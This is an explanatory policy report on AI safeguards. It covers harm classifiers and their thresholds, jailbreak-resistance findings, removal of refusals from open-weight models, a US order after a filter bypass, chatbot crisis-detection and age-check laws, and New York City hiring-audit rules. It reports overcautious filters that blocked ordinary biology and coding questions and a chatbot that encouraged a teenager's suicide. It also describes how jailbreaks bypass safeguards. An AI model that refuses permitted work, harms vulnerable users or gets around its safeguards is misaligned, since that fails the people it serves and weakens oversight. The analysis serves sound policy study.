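Developers can filter at several points. Before training, they can remove harmful material from the data so that the model learns less about it. They can then train the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding those refusals, along with helpful answers to harmless requests. Neither step requires extra software when people use the model.

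Once the model is in use, the developer can add classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine each request before the model answers and each answer before the user sees it. A classifier for an image generator might block a request to undress a named person. Another can check the finished picture and catch nudity that resulted from an innocent-looking request. The developer can also analyse usage over days or weeks and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get prohibited content.

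Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong defence. If one classifier checks requests, another checks answers, and each misses 10% of harmful cases, only 1% get past both, provided the two fail independently. But attackers look for requests that fool every layer at once, and classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss similar cases.

Anthropic published rates for both kinds of error in 2025, when it tested an early version of its classifiers. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The share of ordinary requests that the system refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the classifiers took about 24% more computing power. In a public challenge soon afterwards, one participant still found a universal jailbreak.

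### Moving the threshold

A classifier scores each request for how harmful it appears, and the company blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. Legitimate requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Blocks scores above | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Legitimate requests blocked |
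|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 16 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 159,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 stops 14 more harmful requests but also blocks about 136,000 more legitimate ones. This could be worthwhile to block instructions that might kill thousands of people, but hardly to block mild insults. The European requirement of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards lets each provider choose the threshold, at least until an authority or court objects.

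Better training can improve both figures at once. If a new version of the classifier raises the average score of harmful requests to 4, then with the threshold at 2 it misses only about 2 of them and blocks no more legitimate requests than before.

Anthropic set an extremely cautious threshold for the filters on Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. The biology filter initially blocked almost every biology question, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A journalist set off the filters by asking "What is protein?", as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports. The system passes blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

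This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to early Anthropic data reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, but some users were affected much more than others. A biology teacher could hardly use the model, while a programmer who never mentioned biology might never have triggered that filter. Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable 5 to develop other advanced models, and users at first could not see these restrictions. The company admitted a mistake, apologized and made the restrictions visible, Fortune (2026) reports. Visibility also matters for accuracy, because people can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

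In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and in its tests the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier getting better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, and says it checked that the new version still generally caught the risky ones. But it didn't publish the share of risky questions missed before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a looser threshold.

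### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides the broadest official evidence on how filters withstand attack. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These attacks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

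However, the time the experts needed had risen steeply. They compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert took ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Breaking the later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. In its press release, the UK government described "huge strides" and a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

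The arithmetic is right, since seven hours is 42 times ten minutes. The institute credits the improvement to measures that several companies added, such as new safety training and real-time monitoring. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did, and the rise is good evidence that additional layers of safeguards deter casual misuse.

But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and both tests covered the same subject, one of the most heavily defended. Seven hours is also less than a working day for one specialist, a trivial expense for a government weapons programme. Once someone shares a jailbreak, the next user needs only minutes, until the company notices and repairs the weakness. A filter's strength therefore depends partly on how quickly the company can repair it, which expert hours don't measure. However, a user who gets an answer may still be unable to cause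 harm, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack tried, with no universal jailbreak found for less than an estimated $14,000. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models, and the weaker two were xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

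GPT-5.6 may still be vulnerable despite that result. The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's own documentation, reports that the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests up to the model's launch, some of them within hours. Its testers had extensive access that ordinary attackers lack. FAR.AI's result sets a lower limit only on the cost of the attacks it tried, so a better-informed attacker may pay less.

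### Uneven protection

The AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so lawmakers can't assume that filters will improve automatically as models do. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). More capable models can even be easier to attack if a request makes sense to the model but not to the weaker system monitoring it.

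How much a company spends on its defences and where it applies them matter more. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Companies have concentrated on biological weapons, where a failure could be catastrophic. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content.

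Filters can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones more easily in some subjects than in others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, so a strict filter inconveniences few legitimate users. People who defend software routinely look for weaknesses in it, and their requests can look the same as an attacker's. Sexual deepfakes are difficult to filter because their legality depends on consent, which a classifier can't determine from the picture. The person in a photograph and a stalker could submit identical requests to edit it. A general image generator can avoid this problem by refusing to make any sexual images of real people, though this also blocks some lawful ones.

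The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is therefore weak support for the European ban, because it concerns text about biology. Grok's record in January is more relevant to image generators. An authority enforcing the ban will need tests of the specific product with the kind of request at issue.

### Models that anyone can download

Filters work worst on open-weight models, because users can leave out the classifiers as easily as they can leave out a watermark. Refusal training is part of the model, but the AI Security Institute says basic techniques can cheaply remove it. Developers also can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

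Removing harmful material from the training data is more promising, because it keeps the model from learning that material instead of adding a filter that users can switch off. The institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can prevent dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, but how precise and effective this is in practice remains unclear. Users can also retrain a model on what the developer left out. Sexual images may require little retraining, since a model that has learned what bodies look like already has most of what it needs to produce them.

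The European regulation partly accounts for these limits. Developers of general systems are responsible only for misuse that requires no "significant technical modification", and according to the preamble, corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, for example as open source. If removing a model's refusals counts as a significant modification, a developer could release an image model with a token safeguard and blame whoever removed it, but if it doesn't, hardly any capable open image model could comply. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. The ban already forbids professional users from making the images with any system, but this helps only if authorities can identify the user.

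The institute defends filters while accepting these weaknesses. Developing a model with a given ability costs less every year, so somebody will eventually release one without protection. Strong filters on the best models give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by repairing software before criminals can easily find the flaws. This argument is persuasive for hacking and biological weapons, where the leading closed models are ahead of open ones, but weak for sexual deepfakes, because capable open image models are already available.

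### The order against Claude Fable 5

Governments can also make the opposite mistake and treat any filter failure as disqualifying. The June order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 may be an example. The Commerce Department issued it three days after the model's release and also applied it to Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

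Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government has not published the order. Most of what the public knows about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

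Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can check it because several of those models were publicly available.

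If a single narrow bypass was the only reason for the order, the government applied a standard that no leading model could meet. The British institute had jailbroken every system it had tested, with much broader bypasses. The order also did not cover Anthropic's older models, although their filters were weaker. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by the security firm 0DIN in which 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown interrupted the tests of Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum.

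A better argument for the order is that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. Only the filters keep the public from using those abilities, so even a minor bypass is a reason to check whether a serious one exists. Officials might reasonably have wanted a few weeks to do that. But the government has not publicly given this reason, and a temporary restriction for this reason would not have needed to single out foreigners.

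The department withdrew the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first measure. The scale would give officials an option between ignoring a jailbreak and recalling the model, though they would also be using it to judge the companies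 that drafted it.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so programmers lost some legitimate use of the model. The gap it closed had given attackers no advantage in Anthropic's own tests.

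## Crisis filters and age checks in chatbot laws

Laws on companion chatbots rely on filters to detect when a user is in danger, which is harder than blocking a dangerous request. A companion chatbot is an AI system that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Some of these laws also require the company to find out whether the user is a child. Legislators in 37 US states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

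### What the laws require

The main texts are New York's companion law, California's SB 243, its successor SB 1119 (known as Adam's Law), and the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress.

| Duty | New York | SB 243 | Adam's Law | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect suicidal statements | "Reasonable efforts" | Implied by the duty to refer users | Yes, for child users | No |
| Refer users to help | Yes | Yes | Yes, with extra steps if the threat is imminent | No |
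| Block sexual content for minors | No | "Reasonable measures" | "Reasonable measures" | Fines for knowing or reckless violations |
| Establish age | No | No | Yes, or treat every user as a child | Yes, with "reasonable certainty" |
| Status | In force since November 5, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed September 10, 2026; most duties start July 1, 2027 | Senate committee approved it on April 30, 2026; not law |

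New York requires companies that offer an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The companion must also state at least every three hours that it isn't human. Fines can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

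The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires a protocol, which must keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law's extra protections for minors, such as break reminders and limits on sexual content, apply only if the operator "knows" the user is a minor, so a company that avoids learning its users' ages has fewer duties.

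The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until users proved they were adults. The version that Congress published after the committee vote also sets fines of up to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that urges minors to kill themselves. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a competing June proposal by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff that focuses on safety, privacy and parental control. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has advanced four further proposals. These conflict with a package that the House has passed and that several senators call "toothless".

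### Adam's Law

California named its second law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires operators to assess and reduce risks to children and submit to independent audits. By default, a child may chat for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, or discouraging a child from talking to an adult.

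Under California's new chatbot law, an operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator must tell a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) overstates this duty when it reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The June version of the bill was stricter, requiring notice to linked parents within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

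The law also deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors. The deletion appears to take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California statutes, but most of the replacement duties start in July, so there may be six months when neither set applies.

### What parents and legislators said

Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that a homework helper had gradually become a confidant and then a "suicide coach". His wife Maria testified in Sacramento the following April, reading transcripts in which the chatbot presented itself as her son's closest confidant (Particle.news, *California Bill to Police AI Chatbots for Kids Clears First Senate Panel*). Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026), citing court filings, said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had.

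Legislators mostly responded by blaming the companies' motives. At the committee vote on the GUARD Act, Hawley said "This has got to stop" and that no amount of profit justified the harm to families (Medill, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a co-author of Adam's Law, said in a California State Senate release that tech had for too long "put profit ahead" of children's safety. This reasoning assumes that companies could already protect children if they chose to.

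The Raine case partly supports that assumption. According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are right, the software detected the danger and made referrals, the main things New York's law and SB 243 require, and Adam still died. The failure was in the response after detection, which only Adam's Law addresses in much detail.

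McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies are also seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products from the rules. OpenAI backed Adam's Law and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill built on youth safety measures the company had long supported (OpenAI, 2026).

### How a chatbot recognizes a crisis

The simplest detector is a classifier that scores each message on its own and flags statements such as "I want to die". The system then shows a crisis line number or sends the conversation to a more cautious model.

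The base-rate problem is severe here because few users are in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, a classifier that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 wrong ones, making about 88% of its flags wrong. This is tolerable if a flag only brings up a phone number. But if each flag alerted a parent, thousands of families would get a frightening message by mistake, which is a good argument for the high threshold in Adam's Law.

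People in crisis often speak indirectly. They may say that their family would be better off without them, or ask who would look after their dog. Either remark could have an innocent explanation, so a detector that checks one message at a time will not flag it.

A detector that reads the whole conversation can add up weak signs, even when no single message is alarming. Suppose a user starts with the average risk of 0.15% and makes ten remarks, each twice as likely to come from a person in crisis as from anyone else. Each remark doubles the odds. After one, the probability is still only 0.3%, but after ten, the odds are 1,024 times higher and the probability is about 61%. Real remarks overlap in meaning, so ten of them carry less information than this.

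Reading the whole conversation is also difficult, because it may run for months across many sessions and the detector may have access to only part of it. Signs of a crisis may appear in only a handful of messages among thousands about homework. Someone also has to decide how much evidence justifies interrupting, since the user may have confided in the chatbot because it didn't react with alarm.

New York's law and SB 243 base the referral on what the user "expresses", so a company could argue that a message-by-message classifier is enough. Adam's Law uses the test of an "imminent" threat, which requires judging a person's state over time. Clinicians who know a patient find that difficult, and the statute sets no acceptable error rate for the software.

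### Tests of chatbots on questions about suicide

The best-designed independent test covers single questions. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinical experts rate 30 hypothetical questions by how risky a direct answer would be. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, collecting 9,000 responses.

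ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions that the experts considered very low-risk, such as requests for statistics, and never directly answered the very high-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels of risk in between, and a high-risk question was about as likely to get a direct answer as a very low-risk one. Gemini was much less likely to answer directly, but it also refused requests for basic facts. A law that counted refusals would rank Gemini first, although Gemini would have given little information to a worried parent.

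This test could not show what happens over hundreds of messages. In August 2025, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

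One likely reason is that a model predicts its next reply from everything that came before. In a long conversation, most of that text is the user expressing their outlook and the model replying sympathetically, so the model becomes more likely to continue in the same tone. Training examples also tend to be shorter than the conversations in which people become attached to a chatbot.

Two months later, OpenAI published figures for an updated GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader rated 91% of the new version's answers as meeting the company's standards, compared with 77% for the August version. In long conversations, OpenAI reported reliability above 95%. The improvement is substantial, but OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and built the grader.

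The remaining failures are also numerous at ChatGPT's scale. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week, and a 5% failure rate among them would affect 60,000. The true number is probably lower because OpenAI picked hard cases for its test, and an answer can fall short of the company's standards without doing harm.

All of these rates describe models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, so the rates are poor evidence of how well or badly the version a teenager uses today performs. OpenAI has also changed the product around the model, launching ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, according to Gizmodo.

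Adam's Law addresses the risk that safety measures weaken in long conversations, and it describes this failure more exactly than most AI laws describe the weaknesses of the techniques they require. Before an operator turns on memory of past conversations by default for users of 16 or 17, it must have "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its safety measures. The statute suggests limiting conversations with many turns as one such guardrail. The one-hour default also helps, though a user can exchange well over a hundred messages with a chatbot in an hour.

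### How companies establish age

The weakest age check is asking for the user's age. California's age-signal system relies on the birth date or age that someone, ideally a parent, enters when setting up a phone or computer. The device then sends each app the user's age bracket. A child who sets up the device alone can enter any age. Under Adam's Law, operators use this signal first, and if they can't get one, they use an age determination under another state law. The GUARD Act would not accept a self-reported birth date as sufficient.

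Age estimation from behaviour uses a program trained on accounts whose owners' ages are known. OpenAI's version uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the hours the person is active, and the age they gave. It doesn't require a document or photograph, but a new account provides little data, and the program may mistake an adult who asks for help with a child's homework for a pupil. OpenAI defaults to the teenage experience when the estimate is uncertain, and lets adults prove their age.

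Estimating age from faces works similarly. Developers train a neural network on many photographs of people of known age, and it learns which features, such as skin texture and facial proportions, go with which ages. It can do this without identifying the person. But people of the same age can look several years apart, so no amount of training makes the estimate exact.

In 2024, NIST tested six programs that estimate age from faces. On a set of visa photographs, the best average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in a similar test in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Newer programs may do better, but even a small average error matters near a legal limit, because the program has to distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. The Australian government's 2025 trial of age checks also found face estimation less reliable for people within a few years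 of the age limit.

Identity checks are more precise. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and usually their own face, and software checks that the document is genuine and that the two faces match. The checks still fail when someone borrows a document, when a child uses an account that an adult opened, or when an adult has no suitable document. They also create a collection of sensitive records. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to settle a dispute about their age. The GUARD Act would require companies to limit the data they collect and encrypt it in transit, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

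### How many adults are stopped and how many minors pass

Suppose a face program's estimates follow a bell curve around the person's true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Its average error is then about two years, much better than NIST's best result in 2024. The company can admit people whose estimated age is at least 18, or set a higher threshold to keep out more minors. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 people of each age, all halfway between birthdays, so the 17-year-olds are exactly 17½.

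| Must look at least | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds stopped | 30-year-olds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 159 | 421 | 159 | 0 |
| 21 | 14 | 81 | 579 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 964 | 14 |

With the limit at 18, the program lets in two out of five 17-year-olds. Raising the limit to 25 blocks practically all 17-year-olds but also nearly every 20-year-old. A company can send those young adults to an identity check, so in practice a strict limit requires most people in their early twenties to show a document to use the service.

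The GUARD Act's "reasonable certainty" standard doesn't specify which row of the table is good enough. More important, the ban applies only if the age check "determines that an individual is a minor", so a company that ran a reasonable check and wrongly admitted thousands of 17-year-olds would not have broken it. This comes close to counting the use of an age check as compliance, although the bill does require companies to repeat the checks periodically.

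The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates consider the bill's language too broad. The bill's definition of a companion gives their view some support, because it can include a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and responds to users' "emotional disclosures", which many general assistants arguably do. Adults might then need to prove their age to use a wide range of products.

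Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective approaches carried over from social media, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. "Ineffective" goes too far, since a face-based age check with a strict limit can stop most minors who use their own face. The better objections are that age checks burden adults and that minors turned away by one service can go to another with weaker checks.

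Adam's Law lets an operator avoid the trade-off by skipping the age check and giving every user the protections meant for children. Adults would then face the time limits too, unless the operator actually knew they were not children, so companies with many adult customers will probably prefer to check. For a small service, though, this option avoids both kinds of error.

### Whether an imperfect safeguard helps

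A crisis filter can be worth having even if it misses some people. Suicidal crises are often short, and measures that only delay people, such as making dangerous means harder to reach, have saved lives even though a determined person could get around them. Showing a crisis number at the right moment might do the same for some users, and it takes almost no effort. Similarly, an age check that stops half of all 15-year-olds leaves fewer of them exposed than no check.

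This is a strong reason to require the safeguards, but a weaker reason to leave their performance unmeasured. A filter that shows a crisis line number and then lets the conversation continue may reassure the company and parents without changing much for the user. A ban could also take a chatbot away from a teenager who has confided in nobody else, and the GUARD Act doesn't require companies to tell the people they turn away where else to get help.

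Nobody yet has the outcome data to settle how large these effects are. OpenAI's 0.15% figure measures how many people show signs of crisis, not what happened to them afterward. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A high number could mean that the filter works well, that it raises many false alarms, or that many users are in distress. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but not to find out whether anyone contacted the crisis service.

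An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, with independent auditors checking their compliance, according to a California Legislature analysis. According to a later analysis by the Legislature, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost some supporters because of this and other changes. James Steyer, who heads the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", as The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reports. The count of how often the chatbot brought up suicide would have been especially useful, because that number stood out in Adam Raine's case.

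Adam's Law restores independent audits, but they check whether the company has followed the statute, and the reports the attorney general receives are confidential. To learn whether the safeguards prevent harm, researchers would need to compare similar users with and without them and follow up on whether those users sought help. They could do this, for example, while a company introduces a new filter in stages.

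## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants. The rules under it prescribe the auditor's calculations, whereas most chatbot laws require safeguards without specifying how to measure them. But neither Local Law 144 nor its rules set a result that the software has to reach. An employer can publish an audit that shows a large gap between men and women and, as far as this law is concerned, keep using the tool.

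### Who needs an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends people who have applied for a job or a promotion. A program that ranks CVs is a typical example. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the narrow definition set by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's.

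Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. If two companies use the same program, but only one gives the program's score more weight than any other factor, only that company needs an audit. Applicants cannot tell which company that is.

An employer within the law's scope may use the tool only if an independent auditor has examined it in the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, but doesn't need the city's approval. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualities the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, though the rules don't require the employer to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and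 $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides this by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's ratio is 0.98. Black applicants have a rate of 44% against 52% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median score of all applicants.

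Under a US federal guideline, agencies generally regard such a ratio as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths, or 0.8. Adverse impact means that a practice screens out one group disproportionately, whether or not the employer intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, calls this threshold "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

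Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the convention. The city's guidance says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. The complaints page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the lack of an audit, a published summary or a notice as grounds for reporting an employer, but not a low ratio.

The city reminds employers that other laws against discrimination still apply, so the council may have intended the audits mainly to inform applicants and other regulators. Some journalists expected more. Gerchick and colleagues cite a 2023 headline saying that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

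### Small groups and chance

An impact ratio can vary widely by chance when a group is small. Suppose the most selected group has a rate of 50%. If the tool selects 8 of the 20 people in another group, that group's ratio is 0.80, which satisfies the convention. If it selects 7, the ratio is 0.70. A tool that gave everyone the same 50% chance would select 7 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time. In a group of 200, the same tool would produce a ratio below 0.8 only about 0.2% of the time.

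Dividing applicants by both sex and race often produces small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". They fall into 14 combined groups of 4 to 20 people, and ten have ratios below 0.8. The lowest is 0.33, for twelve Asian women. Nobody could tell from these numbers alone how much of the gap is due to bias rather than chance.

The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate. But a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how reliable its ratio is. An auditor must calculate the ratio for a group of 4 people out of 168, yet may omit it for a group of 1,900 out of 100,000, which is more than large enough for a precise figure.

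### How pooling can hide a disparity

Auditors can combine several employers' data to get larger groups, but the combined data can hide a disparity that exists at every employer.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 16 of 20 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Second employer | 20 of 100 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 36 of 120 (30%) | 63 of 120 (52.5%) | 1.75 |

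Both employers select women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men. In the combined data, women appear strongly favoured because most of them applied to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

The city's rules allow this kind of pooling. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other companies' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. According to the city's guidance, the companies don't need to have been hiring for the same type of job. The published summary must explain where the data came from but doesn't have to give separate results for each employer. An auditor could avoid the problem by calculating the ratios within each company before combining them, but the rules don't require this.

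### Few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested what a job seeker could find in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then emailed employers to check for anything the students had missed. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

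The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. More important, the study could not establish how many employers had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

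Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers have good reason to publish selectively. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low published ratio as evidence, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues calculate at no more than $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

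### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. An industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. This software often includes automated screening, though the law would not cover all of it.

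In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Groups are smaller in the comparisons involving race, so chance may account for some of the low ratios. The 53% figure therefore does not establish that half of the tools discriminate.

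Missing data made the results even harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those with known data. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90 between the women's selection rate and the men's, while another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 30% and the ratio 0.60. If they were all women it selected, the women's rate would be 63%, well above the men's 50%.

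Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to a more realistic 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real applicants. The rules allow test data if an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors counted scores from a random number generator as test data, but such scores give every large group a ratio near 1, however biased the real tool is. When an audit used real data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on the websites of JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to share some results, possibly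 because their data was pooled.

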